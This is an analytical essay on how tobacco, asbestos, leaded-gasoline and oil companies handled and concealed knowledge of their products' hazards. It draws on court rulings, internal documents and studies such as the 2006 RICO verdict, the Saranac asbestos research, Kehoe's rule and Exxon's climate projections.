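The federal government sued the companies in September 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress wrote with organised crime in mind. RICO prohibits running an "enterprise" through a pattern of certain crimes, including fraud by mail or broadcast. The enterprise was the cigarette makers and their trade bodies working together. The government had to prove that they had a scheme to defraud the public and that each defendant had committed at least two related acts to advance it. Mailing a press release could count as one act. The government alleged 148 such acts, and the judge listed 108 in her opinion. The defendants' own admissions were enough to establish 79.

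A judge heard the case without a jury. Two months before the trial, she fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because eleven of its senior executives and officers had broken an order to preserve evidence, according to the Justice Department's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. She also barred the eleven from testifying. The trial opened on 21 September 2004 and lasted nine months, with live evidence from 84 witnesses and written evidence from 162.

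In her ruling of 17 August 2006, which contains more than 4,000 findings of fact, the judge found that the companies had:

- falsely denied that smoking causes disease, and that secondhand smoke does;
- falsely denied that nicotine is addictive, and that they controlled nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted;
- misrepresented "light" and "low tar" cigarettes as less harmful;
- falsely denied that they marketed to young people;
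- suppressed research and documents that would have revealed the truth.

The companies defended their "light" cigarette labels by arguing that the Federal Trade Commission had approved them. They also compared the cigarettes to low-fat cookies, saying everyone understands that a person who eats enough of them will still get plenty of fat. The appeals judges found that the commission had never approved the words, and they rejected the comparison because smokers adjust their puffing without noticing. Some "light" cigarettes also had more tar than the same company's regular cigarettes, so their labels were literally inaccurate.

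The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* quotes the judge's finding that the companies' marketing was "a substantial contributing factor to youth smoking initiation". She also found that their programmes to prevent youth smoking were not designed to work. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that internal documents showed the real purpose of such programmes was to fight regulation. The appeals court did not rule on the youth marketing findings, because the judge had ordered no remedy that depended on them.

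The government failed to prove one important claim, that the companies had deliberately held back feasible designs for a less hazardous cigarette. The rest of the factual record is unusually secure. According to the Justice Department's brief, the companies' lawyer told the appeals court that the companies disagreed with the findings but were not challenging any of them.

The remedies were modest for such a severe ruling. The judge prohibited further deception, banned words such as "light" and "low tar", and ordered the companies to open their litigation documents to the public and publish corrective statements. She refused to appoint a monitor or to order a national programme to help smokers quit. The government had also sought $280 billion in past profits, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Racketeering Verdict*, but the appeals court ruled out that claim during the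 trial. The companies argued that no order was necessary because their 1998 settlement with the states already restrained them. The judge disagreed, partly because they had not fully complied with it.

The corrective statements took another eleven years to appear. The companies appealed over the wording, and in 2015 they persuaded the appeals court to remove a sentence announcing that they had "deliberately deceived the American public". In 2017 they also had the phrase "Here is the truth" removed. The first statements appeared in newspapers and on television on 26 November 2017, almost 64 years after the Frank Statement. They reached cigarette packs in 2018 and shops in 2023.

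### Selling a deadly product and lying about it

The case was about fraud, so the ruling does not settle whether selling cigarettes is wrong in itself. Many people think the real offence was the lying. On this view, adults may take serious risks with their own lives, and a shop does nothing wrong by selling a motorcycle to someone who understands the dangers. The cigarette makers could likewise have sold their product honestly. Instead they misled buyers about the disease, the addiction and the supposedly safer brands. Without the truth about these, smokers never properly accepted the risk, so the companies imposed it on them.

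This argument depends on the lies having deceived people. If every smoker already knew the truth, trying to deceive them was still wrong, but it does not make the companies responsible for the deaths in the same way. The companies made a similar point on appeal, arguing that the public knew smoking was dangerous, so their denials could not have mattered to a reasonable buyer. The D.C. Circuit answered that fraud requires only that the *subject* of the lie be important to a reasonable person, whether or not anyone believes the lie. That is a sensible rule for punishing fraud, but it does not settle how far the companies were morally responsible for the deaths.

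The best evidence that smokers did know comes from the economist W. Kip Viscusi. *Do Smokers Underestimate Risks?* (Viscusi, 1990) used a national survey of 3,119 people and found that smokers and non-smokers alike greatly overestimated the risk of lung cancer, and that people who thought the risk was higher were less likely to smoke. According to Reason's *Up in Smoke* (1993), smokers put the risk at 37% on average, while the Surgeon General's estimate was 5% to 10%. Viscusi also asked how many of 100 smokers would die from any illness caused by smoking. Smokers answered 47 on average, and he put the true number between 18 and 36.

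Viscusi later testified for the companies in the racketeering case. In *Defendants' Written Direct Examination of W. Kip Viscusi*, he called smoking's risks the best known of any widely used product and said that nearly everyone understood how hard it could be to quit. If he is right, smokers overestimated the danger and smoked anyway, so giving them accurate figures might have led more people to smoke.

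The figures are less favourable to the companies than they look. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco kills up to half of users who do not quit, so an answer of 47 in 100 seems about right for lifelong smokers. The surveys also came late. Viscusi told the court that people had overestimated the hazards for "at least the past 20 years", which goes back only to the mid-1980s. Someone who started smoking in January 1954, when the Frank Statement was published, might have been a smoker for 30 years by then.

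The psychologist Paul Slovic questioned what the surveys measured. In *Do Adolescent Smokers Know the Risks?* (1998), he objected that Viscusi assumes people understand the risk if they can estimate how many smokers will fall ill. But a smoker can give a high number for smokers in general and still expect not to fall ill. In *Rejoinder* (2000), Slovic called this optimism bias and added that Viscusi had not shown that smokers grasp how the danger accumulates.

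Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day for 40 years gets through 292,000 of them. If the habit has a one-in-two chance of killing him, the average risk per cigarette is

0.5 / 292,000 ≈ 1 in 584,000.

If the lifetime risk of smoking is divided evenly among all the cigarettes smoked, the risk from each one is small enough to ignore. The real risk, however, rises steeply with the years of smoking. A 16-year-old who plans to stop at 20 may know the lifetime figure and see no reason to apply it to herself. Her mistake is about her own future behaviour, which Viscusi's question about 100 smokers does not test.

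Nicotine is likely to make her forecast wrong. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in the late 1980s that even a well-informed choice to become addicted deserves little respect, because the person gives up part of her ability to choose later, much as if she sold herself into slavery. That comparison is too strong, because millions of smokers have quit and no slave could leave by trying hard enough. But a person who wants to stop and keeps failing is not renewing her consent each time she buys a pack. The Tobacco Institute's memo about "free choice" made much the same argument from the industry's side.

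The defence is weaker still because, according to the trial findings, most new smokers were under 18. Viscusi testified that young people estimate the risks even higher than adults do and take them into account in a similar way. That may be true, but societies do not usually hold children to lasting bargains just because they can state the terms, so a company that recruits customers at 15 can't still rely on their consent when they are 50.

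The surveys show that by the 1980s the industry had failed to hide the link with cancer, but not that most smokers had accepted the risk they were running. Deception also did harm that a survey of beliefs would not measure. A smoker with an accurate idea of the danger could still put off quitting because "light" cigarettes seemed like a reasonable compromise.

### If the companies had been candid

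If the companies had been honest in the Frank Statement, they would have told readers in 1954 that they had found carcinogens in the smoke and that cigarettes probably caused lung cancer. They would also have admitted that nicotine was addictive once they understood it. Many people would have smoked anyway. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, the year after the Surgeon General's report, and the share did not fall below 12% until the early 2020s, after decades of warnings, higher taxes and smoking bans. But honesty ten years before that report would probably have saved a great many lives, and adults who then chose to start smoking would have had much less to complain about.

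One company, a small maker of discount cigarettes called Liggett, admitted in the 1990s that smoking causes cancer and is addictive. It also put disclosures on its packs and helped the government against its former allies. The judge in the racketeering case imposed no orders on Liggett because she did not expect it to deceive people again. That was the right result under fraud law, even though Liggett went on selling cigarettes.

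Honesty would have removed the worst moral charge against the industry, but several others would remain. A warning on a pack does not protect smokers' children from the smoke, and it does little for customers who were already addicted when it appeared. A company that sets nicotine levels to keep people smoking also wrongs those who want to stop, even if it discloses this on the label. A company that was fully candid, sold only to informed adults, and did not design its product to keep them addicted would be in a much better moral position. Reasonable people could still object to a business that expects to kill so many of its regular customers, though those customers would, for the most part, have agreed to the risk.

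## Controlling the research on a hazard: asbestos and leaded gasoline

The cigarette makers spent decades disputing research that outsiders had already published. Companies that sold asbestos and leaded gasoline could often intervene before publication, because they paid for much of the research and employed the doctors who examined the workers. The asbestos companies kept results from the people breathing the dust. The lead industry mostly left the key studies undone or paid friendly scientists to do them.

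### Keeping asbestosis quiet

Asbestosis, the lung scarring that asbestos causes, has no cure and usually takes ten to twenty-five years to show. Doctors knew about it well before the 1930s. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* dates the first published X-ray evidence to 1918 and notes that American and Canadian insurers soon began refusing to cover asbestos workers. A foreman in Massachusetts filed the first official US compensation claim in 1927.

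In the 1930s and 1940s, Sumner Simpson, the president of the brake-lining maker Raybestos-Manhattan, exchanged letters about the disease with Vandiver Brown, the chief lawyer at Johns-Manville. In 1935 an editor of *Asbestos*, a trade magazine, asked Simpson for permission to publish an article on it. Simpson wrote to Brown on 1 October, "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." He added that the magazine had been "very decent" about not reprinting British articles, according to *Five Decades of Deceit*, a law firm's collection of excerpts. The Asbestos Podcast's *The Less Said About Asbestos, the Better* quotes the two men's agreement that asbestosis should "receive the minimum of publicity". (A law firm that represents asbestos victims sponsors the podcast.)

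Lawyers obtained the letters from Raybestos-Manhattan's files in the 1970s. A judge who read them saw "a conscious effort by the industry in the 1930s to downplay" the danger, or arguably suppress information about it, for fear of lawsuits, according to a 1978 news report reposted on Common Dreams (2024).

The letters show that two executives wanted to keep asbestosis out of a magazine read by people in the American trade, some of whom decided whether a workshop had fans and masks. They do not show that the companies hid the disease from scientists, since British journals were discussing it openly.

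Insurers also had a stake in what the public learned. Anthony Lanza, a doctor at the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company, published a survey of asbestos workers in 1935. The podcast reports that the survey found scarring in 87% of the long-term workers and that the companies had the text edited before publication. *MetLife and its corporate allies* (2013), which draws on corporate documents from litigation, argues that the insurer's interests did much to delay public knowledge of the dust diseases.

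### The Saranac contract

The Saranac Laboratory in upstate New York was the leading American centre for animal research on dust diseases. In November 1936, a group of asbestos companies agreed to pay the laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, to study asbestos dust. The companies would own the results. According to The Asbestos Podcast, Brown organised the contract, which also gave the companies control over publication.

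The results under this contract concerned a danger to thousands of workers who were not party to it and had no other way to learn what the laboratory found. That made it different from the confidential tests companies often buy, where there is nothing wrong with a firm wanting to see its own results first.

Nobody had asked Gardner to look for tumours, but he found them in nine of 11 mice that had inhaled chrysotile, the most widely used type of asbestos. That rate, 81.8%, was about six times the usual rate for mice of that kind at the laboratory. Gardner reported the figure to Johns-Manville in 1943.

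The evidence was weak because there were few mice, they came from a strain prone to tumours, and Gardner did not study a group of unexposed mice at the same time. He knew this and applied to the National Cancer Institute for $10,000 to do a better experiment, but a committee turned him down in January 1944. According to the podcast, Gardner advised leaving cancer out of the report for the time being. He died in 1946.

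Two years later, the laboratory sent its sponsors a report on the asbestos experiments. One sponsor, the asbestos manufacturer Keasbey & Mattison (1948), wrote to Brown that the report was confidential and belonged to those who had paid for the work. The company called the tumour experiments inconclusive and asked the laboratory to delete the paragraph headed "Neoplasm" (tumour) and leave human asbestosis for a separate, later report. The laboratory published a version in 1951 that omitted the mouse cancers, according to *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (Schepers, 1995).

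The Quebec Asbestos Mining Association sponsored a follow-up study, which nobody ever published. That is much harder to excuse than cutting a paragraph about 11 mice, which a careful editor might also have done. Between 1951 and 1953, the laboratory ran this better experiment, which Gardner had designed, with 179 mice breathing chrysotile and 181 breathing clean air. After 14 months, 9.5% of the exposed mice had tumours, against 5.5% of the others. By the time all the mice had died, the exposed group's tumour rate was 5.7 times that of the others.

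These figures come from Gerrit Schepers, who became the laboratory's director in 1954 and wrote about them about forty years later. He was defending Gardner against Philip Enterline, who had interpreted the tumours of the early 1940s as benign. Schepers took a side in that dispute, but it concerns only the early tumours.

Schepers also describes finding files at Saranac in 1949 on 11 Quebec asbestos workers who had died with cancer. The mining association's lawyer had brought them there himself. When Schepers mentioned the 11 cases to the doctors who ran the mining companies' clinics, they were astonished, because they knew of only six cancers, all in current employees. The lawyer had been collecting cases among men who had left the companies. This was an unusually deliberate case of collective knowledge, in which the clinics had one part of the evidence, the lawyer had the other, and only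 the lawyer knew about both.

### What the companies told their workers

Asbestosis gets worse with further exposure, so a worker who learns of it early can protect himself by leaving the trade. Some company doctors decided not to tell workers who had it. In 1949 Kenneth Smith, a Johns-Manville doctor in Quebec, advised against informing men whose X-rays showed the disease but who could still work. He reasoned that if they didn't know, they could live and work in peace and the company would benefit from their experience.

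Smith may have meant part of this kindly, since doctors at the time often kept bad news from patients and he had no treatment to offer. But unlike most cancer patients whose surgeons hid a diagnosis, these workers went back to the asbestos that had made them ill.

Charles Roemer, who had worked for the manufacturer Unarco, testified in 1984 about a meeting in the early 1940s with Johns-Manville's president, Lewis Brown, and his brother Vandiver. One of the brothers called Unarco's managers fools for notifying employees who had asbestosis. Roemer asked whether he would let them work until they dropped dead. According to Roemer's testimony, as quoted by the claimants' law firm Baron & Budd, he answered, "Yes. We save a lot of money that way." The quote rests on one man's memory of a conversation four decades earlier, and he was not sure which brother had spoken. But by his account Unarco did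 tell its workers, so silence was not simply the custom of the time.

Other managers took some precautions. An August 1936 memo in the online archive ToxicDocs (1936) discusses a medical survey that found asbestosis among workers in Jersey City. The memo recommends giving some of them respirators immediately, and it also expresses concern that men with tuberculosis might blame their jobs for the disease.

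### Selikoff's union records

The companies did not control every source of data. The insulation workers' union knew who its members were and how long they had worked in the trade. Irving Selikoff, a New York physician, used this information to study men whose health no manufacturer had tracked.

Selikoff presented two studies at the New York Academy of Sciences in October 1964. The Asbestos Podcast's *Selikoff's Warning* reports that in one, his team examined 1,117 insulation workers and found X-ray signs of asbestosis in 339 of the 392 (86%) who had at least twenty years of exposure. It also reports that in the other, lung cancer had killed union members at seven times the expected rate. A press clipping in ToxicDocs puts the number of lung cancer deaths at 53 out of 307 deaths. Ten more members had died of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that is very rare without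 asbestos exposure.

In a 1945 study of the same trade, researchers examined insulation workers in US Navy shipyards, found three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of those men had been in the trade for less than ten years, too short a time for most cases to appear. Selikoff reached a different conclusion largely because he studied men who had been exposed for long enough.

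*Selikoff Timeline & Asbestos Litigation History (Revised)*, on the lawyer's blog Schachtman Law, says that Selikoff was wrong on many issues and that his prestige outgrew his evidence, but it credits him with publicising the dangers of heavy, long-term exposure.

### Borel and the duty to warn

Clarence Borel installed insulation in Texas from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. At the end of a day he blew dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls". He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed it dissolved in the lungs. He sued eleven manufacturers but died before the trial.

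A jury found for Borel's widow, and in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation*, Judge Wisdom (1973), writing for the federal Fifth Circuit appeals court, upheld the verdict. He held that a manufacturer must know what an expert in its field would know and must test its products, with research "commensurate with the dangers involved". Its warnings must be designed to reach the workers who handle the product, not just the contractors who employ them. A product useful enough to justify selling can still be unreasonably dangerous without a warning, because the worker has a right to decide whether to take the risk.

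The manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers before about 1968, but their own expert witness agreed that the disease had been common knowledge in the 1930s. They also argued that the danger was obvious, much as tobacco companies later argued in court about smoking. The evidence indicated that none of the asbestos manufacturers had ever tested how their products affected insulation workers or warned those workers of any danger.

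The ruling did not depend on secret documents. Wisdom relied on published medical articles and on the duty to test, and the jury had not found any of the companies grossly negligent. The award was $79,436. But the principle was worth far more than that to later claimants, because a company with a duty to investigate gains no defence by avoiding the research. Thousands of lawsuits followed, and they eventually bankrupted Johns-Manville and many other producers. (In Italy, prosecutors later brought criminal charges over deaths linked to the asbestos company Eternit.)

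Manufacturers could still contest what science had known at a given time. In *Hardy v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation* (1982), the Fifth Circuit refused to let a trial judge treat *Borel* as having settled the matter for other asbestos defendants. California's highest court went further in 1991. Panelli's opinion in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* let manufacturers defend themselves by showing that a risk was neither known nor knowable when they sold the product. "How can one warn of something that is unknowable?" the judge asked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Makers of Hazardous Products Get Legal Shield* (1991). This defense is fair to an honest manufacturer, but a court has to apply it carefully if the defendant helped keep the risk out of the journals.

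### Asbestos law in 2026

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most asbestos products in 1989, but the Fifth Circuit struck the ban down in 1991. The agency issued a narrower ban in March 2024 on the remaining uses of chrysotile asbestos. Chemical industry groups challenged it for going too far, while a union and several public health organisations said it did not go far enough.

On 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the ban. Judge Engelhardt (2026) wrote in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* that none of the challengers had properly shown standing, meaning an injury that entitled them to sue. The ban therefore remains in force, but the court did not decide whether the EPA had made it lawfully. Engelhardt noted in a footnote that another panel of the court had recently struck down a similar rule. That rule covered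 the solvent methylene chloride, and the panel ruled on 15 September, according to Bergeson (2026) in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*.

*No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) points out that the 2024 rule also leaves out the asbestos already in older buildings. Federal workplace and demolition rules cover some of the danger from it. Injured people can and do still sue.

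### Leaded gasoline and the 1925 conference

In October 1924, five workers died and about 35 others fell ill at a Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey, that made tetraethyl lead. Some of the men hallucinated and became violent. Workers had also died at plants in Ohio and elsewhere in New Jersey. New York City and several other places banned leaded gasoline. In May 1925, the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to market the additive, suspended sales.

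Nobody at the time disputed that concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill. The open question was how decades of small lead emissions from millions of cars would affect the general public. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned in April 1925 that poisoning from exhaust would develop "so insidiously" that leaded fuel would be almost universal before the public and the government noticed. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his speech, in which he also asked whether the government would follow scientific advice or let profit come before everything else.

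The US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference in Washington for 20 May. Industry representatives presented the additive as essential to progress, although General Motors' researchers had found that alcohol also stopped engines from knocking. The one-day conference ended with a plan for a committee of independent experts to study the additive.

The committee had about seven months. It examined 252 men in two Ohio cities, mostly drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline. The fuel had been on sale for less than three years, so no one in the study had breathed its exhaust for longer than that, and the study included no children. The committee understood these limits and warned that wider use over a longer time might reveal dangers it had not seen. It urged the government to keep studying the question with public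 money.

The government did not fund that research, and sales resumed. For most of the next four decades, the main American research on lead and health took place at a University of Cincinnati laboratory that depended on money from the lead industry. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, ran the laboratory.

### Kehoe's rule

Kehoe had said at the 1925 conference that the companies would stop selling leaded gasoline if anyone could show that it was actually dangerous to the public. Until then, he said, they saw no reason to give up a valuable product because of a fear. Later writers named this rule after him.

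The rule has some sense to it. Anyone can imagine a danger from a new product, and nobody can prove that something will never hurt anyone. If suspicion alone were enough to stop sales, a competitor or a crank could block almost any invention. Leaded fuel also had a real benefit, since it allowed engines that went further on a gallon.

The rule works tolerably well if someone independent is looking hard for the harm. It fails when the company decides how hard anyone looks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new additive does serious, slow harm. Let *s* be the chance that a study detects the harm if it exists, and assume that the study never raises a false alarm. If the study finds nothing, the remaining chance that the additive is harmful is

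0.5 × (1 − *s*) / (1 − 0.5 × *s*).

A good study, with *s* = 0.9, lowers the probability of danger to about 9%. A poor one, with *s* = 0.1, leaves it at about 47%, close to where it started. Under Kehoe's rule, sales continue after either study because neither has shown harm. The company's chance of having to withdraw the product is 0.5 × *s*, or 45% with the good study and 5% with the poor one. A company that pays for the research therefore has a strong financial reason to prefer the poor study, and an even stronger one to prefer no study.

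Reversing the rule completely would also be a mistake, since no company could prove that a product was harmless at every dose for every person. Borel's duty to test is better. It makes the company do the research, since the company has the product, the workers and the money, and it requires more research where the possible harm is greater.

Kehoe researched lead extensively. He measured it in people's food, blood and waste, found it almost everywhere, and concluded that a certain amount was natural and that the body could get rid of it. One of his comparison groups lived in a Mexican farming village far from traffic, but ate from lead-glazed pottery. He put the danger threshold at about 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now flags young children at 3.5 µg/dL and says that no level is known to be safe.

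He may well have been sincere. *The Polluters* (Howard, 2011), a review of a history of industrial pollution, describes the "often well-meaning" scientists who helped polluters because they trusted their own ability to manage the problem. But sincerity does little to correct a field in which one side pays for nearly all the research, whereas an independent laboratory might have noticed the pottery.

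### Patterson's challenge and the phase-out

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had started out with no interest in public health. He was measuring traces of lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from the modern environment kept contaminating his samples. He built an exceptionally clean laboratory and began to investigate where the lead was coming from. Surface seawater contained far more lead than deep water, which suggested that most of it had arrived recently.

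In 1965 Patterson argued that Kehoe had confused *typical* with *natural*. Everyone had lead in their blood, he said, because industry had spread it everywhere, and Americans carried about a hundred times as much as their distant ancestors. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* later supported the general size of this gap, reporting that a blood level of 10 µg/dL is about a hundred times the estimate for preindustrial children. Patterson's 1969 study of Greenland ice showed that lead rose with industry, and much faster after about 1940.

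Patterson lost oil industry funding after he began publishing on lead pollution. In 1972 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, released a report on airborne lead. Several of its panel members and consultants had ties to the oil and lead additive industries, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. The EPA decided not to rely on the report, but the lead industry used it in publicity to claim there was no health concern.

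In 1973 the EPA ordered reductions in the lead added to gasoline. Ethyl sued, arguing in effect that the agency had to prove actual harm first. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit ruled by a narrow majority that the EPA could act on evidence of a significant risk, rejecting Kehoe's rule as a matter of law. Lead also ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were by then fitting to meet pollution limits, which gave the country another reason to switch to unleaded gasoline.

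Other countries took longer. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* describes how the British additive maker Associated Octel cultivated officials in New Zealand in the 1980s to protect its market. The oil companies that owned most of the country's only refinery were also major shareholders in Octel, but they left the arguing to Octel. Octel's successor, Innospec, pleaded guilty in American and British courts in 2010 over bribes connected with sales of the additive in Iraq and Indonesia. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021, though some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

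### Estimating the harm from lead

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) gives the best-known estimate of the damage: Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, or 2.6 points per person.

They started with blood tests from 11,616 children aged one to four in national surveys between 1976 and 2016, and sorted the children into seven ranges of blood lead. There were no reliable national tests before 1976, so the researchers estimated earlier levels from gasoline sales. For example, they fitted this equation to the years from 1976 to 1993:

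share of children below 5 µg/dL = 0.87 − (7.94 × 10⁻⁶)*L* + (1.77 × 10⁻¹¹)*L*²,

where *L* is the country's leaded gasoline consumption that year. They then put in the consumption figures for 1940 to 1975. The equation matched the years with blood tests closely, and it implies that about 13% of children would have been above 5 µg/dL even with no leaded gasoline, because of other sources such as paint and pipes.

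Finally, they multiplied the number of people in each range by an estimated IQ loss for that range and added the results. For example, about 4.7 million people had childhood levels of at least 30 µg/dL. At 7.4 points each, they account for roughly 35 million of the lost points. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 points each.

The total covers lead from every source, though it is sometimes attributed to leaded gasoline alone, as in *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*. Gasoline was the largest source for most of the period. The method also assumes that gasoline affected blood lead in 1950 much as it did in 1980, which is plausible but impossible to check directly.

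The estimate of IQ losses depends on an analysis by Bruce Lanphear and colleagues that pooled seven long-term studies. Ernhart, who had worked on one of those studies, objected in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* (2006) that the analysis relied on blood tests taken near the time of the IQ test because these gave the strongest association, and she thought family background might explain part of that association. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues replied in *Lead and IQ in Children* (2006) that the investigators, who at first included Ernhart, had agreed on that choice before the analysis. If the pooled analysis overstated the effect of lead by half, the true total would still be about 550 million points. The estimate also leaves out heart disease, everyone who had died by 2015 and the rest of the world.

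### Whether the science was unsettled

Both industries argued in their defence that the science had been uncertain. This is partly true, but it has to be tested separately for each danger and date.

| | Leaded gasoline in 1925 | Asbestos in 1935 |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Lead is a poison; tetraethyl lead had killed workers; cars would spread lead in their exhaust | Asbestos dust scars the lungs and can kill |
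| Suspected | Slow poisoning of the public from exhaust | A link with lung cancer, from the first few case reports |
| Cheap to find out | Whether lead was building up in street dust, and in the same people, year after year | How many long-serving insulation workers had damaged lungs |
| Out of reach | Small losses of intelligence in children | The exact cancer risk at each level of dust |

The defence fails for asbestosis. Wisdom found that by the mid-1930s doctors universally accepted that the dust was hazardous, so companies could have warned workers without new research. By 1935 the insulation trade was also old enough that a company could have X-rayed a few hundred veteran workers, as Selikoff's team did about thirty years later.

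For cancer, the defence is plausible at first, because a careful company doctor in 1935 had only scattered cases to go on. By 1947, Britain's chief inspector of factories had reported lung or pleural cancer in 13.2% of people with asbestosis, ten times the rate for people with silicosis, a similar disease caused by silica dust. After that, a company could reasonably say that the cancer link was unproved, but it had reason to investigate. The Saranac sponsors had even less excuse, because they had seen the results of Gardner's experiments on mice.

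It is harder to say how many people died because of the suppression. Lilienfeld (1991), in *The silence*, argues that the industry and its insurers suppressed the cancer evidence and delayed warnings, and that hundreds of thousands of people died as a result. That may overstate the effect of hiding the research, since companies also failed to warn workers about asbestosis, which was openly described in medical journals.

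The lead companies have a stronger defense about what they knew. Convincing evidence that fairly low levels of lead reduced children's IQ did not appear until 1979, and nobody in 1925 could have detected the effect. The companies were probably not willfully blind either, since slow harm to the public was suspected but not yet highly probable. But they knew that they were about to spread a poison through every city in the country, and that the only official study had lasted seven months. Recklessness seems the fairer charge, and it gets stronger with each decade in which they cited the lack of proof but did not fund independent research that might have supplied it.

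Some of the uncertainty also came from research that companies could have done and didn't. Factory owners were best placed to measure asbestos dust, but *Asbestos and disease* notes that few people measured it in the early years, which is partly why scientists have struggled to work out how the danger rises with the dose.

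## Acting against one's own forecast: Exxon and climate change

Exxon's scientists were studying a harm that had mostly not happened yet, whereas the asbestos and lead companies could have learned much by examining people they had already exposed. The scientists forecast that burning fossil fuels would heat the planet over many decades, by an amount they could give only as a range. Every oil company, power station and motorist would contribute to the warming, and everyone would be affected by it. The case, which the California report on frontier AI policy also uses, raises the questions of whether such a forecast counts as knowledge and what a company that has one should do.

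### What the company's scientists predicted

In July 1977 an Exxon scientist, James Black, briefed the company's management committee on the greenhouse effect. One of his graphs, taken from an outside climate scientist, showed carbon dioxide making the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. In 1982 Exxon's research arm sent managers the company's own projection in a briefing marked "proprietary information for authorized company use only".

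Journalists uncovered many of these documents in 2015, and most of the argument since then has been about their wording. In 2023 Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, checked the numbers. (Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have advised on some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell oil shares.)

"Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections," a 2023 paper in *Science*, reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists. Twelve of these forecast temperature over time and gave the carbon dioxide levels or other warming influences behind the forecast. Seven were internal memos from 1977 to 1985, and five were papers from 1985 to 2003. Some gave high, central and low scenarios, so the twelve contained 16 projections. Company scientists produced 12 of the projections with models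 they had built or run, usually with academic co-authors, and took the other four from outside researchers.

The team digitised the graphs and compared each projection with the warming that thermometers recorded from its publication until 2019, or until the projection ended. Their first test compared the warming per decade. That test can be unfair to a forecaster who understands the climate well but guesses wrongly how much coal the world will burn. The second test therefore compared the warming with the change in radiative forcing, which is the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap. For carbon dioxide the team estimated it, in watts per square metre, as

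Δ*F* = 5.35 × ln(later concentration / starting concentration).

Doubling the carbon dioxide concentration gives a radiative forcing of 5.35 × 0.693, or about 3.7 watts per square meter. The team could then express each projection as degrees of warming per doubling, regardless of its assumptions about future emissions.

A projection passed a test if its difference from the observations could have been zero, within a 95% confidence interval.

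| How the team counted | Passed on warming per decade | Passed on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 projections | 10 (63%) | 12 (75%) |
| Each of the 12 graphs or tables once | 10 (83%) | 9 (75%) |

The often-quoted range of 63 to 83% comes from this table. It is the share of projections that passed, not the accuracy of a typical projection. A vague projection also passes more easily than a precise one. The two graphs that failed on warming per decade had no error bars, which made it harder for them to pass.

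The team also calculated skill scores, which compare a projection's errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that does no better than the no-warming forecast scores zero. The 16 projections averaged 67% on both tests, and the company's own models did slightly better. A set of 18 academic and government projections from 1970 to 2007 averaged 69%. The predictions NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% on warming per decade. The earliest company projection, from 1977, forecast too much warming.

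The company's projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, and the outside ones averaged 0.19 ± 0.03°C. For judging the company, this agreement matters more than the match with later temperatures, which nobody could have known in 1985 and which could have come about by luck. A manager in 1985 could see that the company's own models and the outside ones pointed to similar warming, which was a good reason to believe them. The two sets were not fully independent, since company scientists worked with academics and two projections appear in both, but leaving those two out barely changed the averages.

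The scientists also forecast when human-caused warming would become distinguishable from natural variation. Ten internal reports and one paper from 1979 to 1985 gave estimates, with a median of 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, announced in 1995 that scientists had detected a human effect on the climate.

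### What the company told the public

A 1988 internal memo recommended that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the enhanced greenhouse effect. Some uncertainty was real, because the projections differed on how fast the warming would come. But Supran and colleagues found that none of Exxon's scientists suggested human-caused warming would not happen, and their error ranges were about as wide as academics'.

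The company's chief executives went much further. In 1999 Lee Raymond called climate projections the product of "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In 2000, five years after the IPCC's announcement, he wrote that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. In a 2005 television interview he brought up sunspots and the Earth's wobble. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the climate would differ between 450 and 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide, because "the models simply are not that good".

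In 1982, Exxon projected that the world would be 1.3°C warmer with 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air than with 450. On a logarithmic scale, that increase is about 0.415 of a doubling, so the projection implied roughly 3.1°C of warming per doubling. Climate scientists' best estimate of the long-run warming from a doubling is now 3°C.

Tillerson may never have seen a briefing from 1982, but that is a weak excuse for ExxonMobil, because its scientists were still publishing projections in 1997 and 2003. The effect of burning oil on the climate was also central to the company's business, and in similar circumstances the judges in the tobacco litigation allowed an inference about what executives knew. But no court has yet decided whether Raymond or Tillerson believed what he said.

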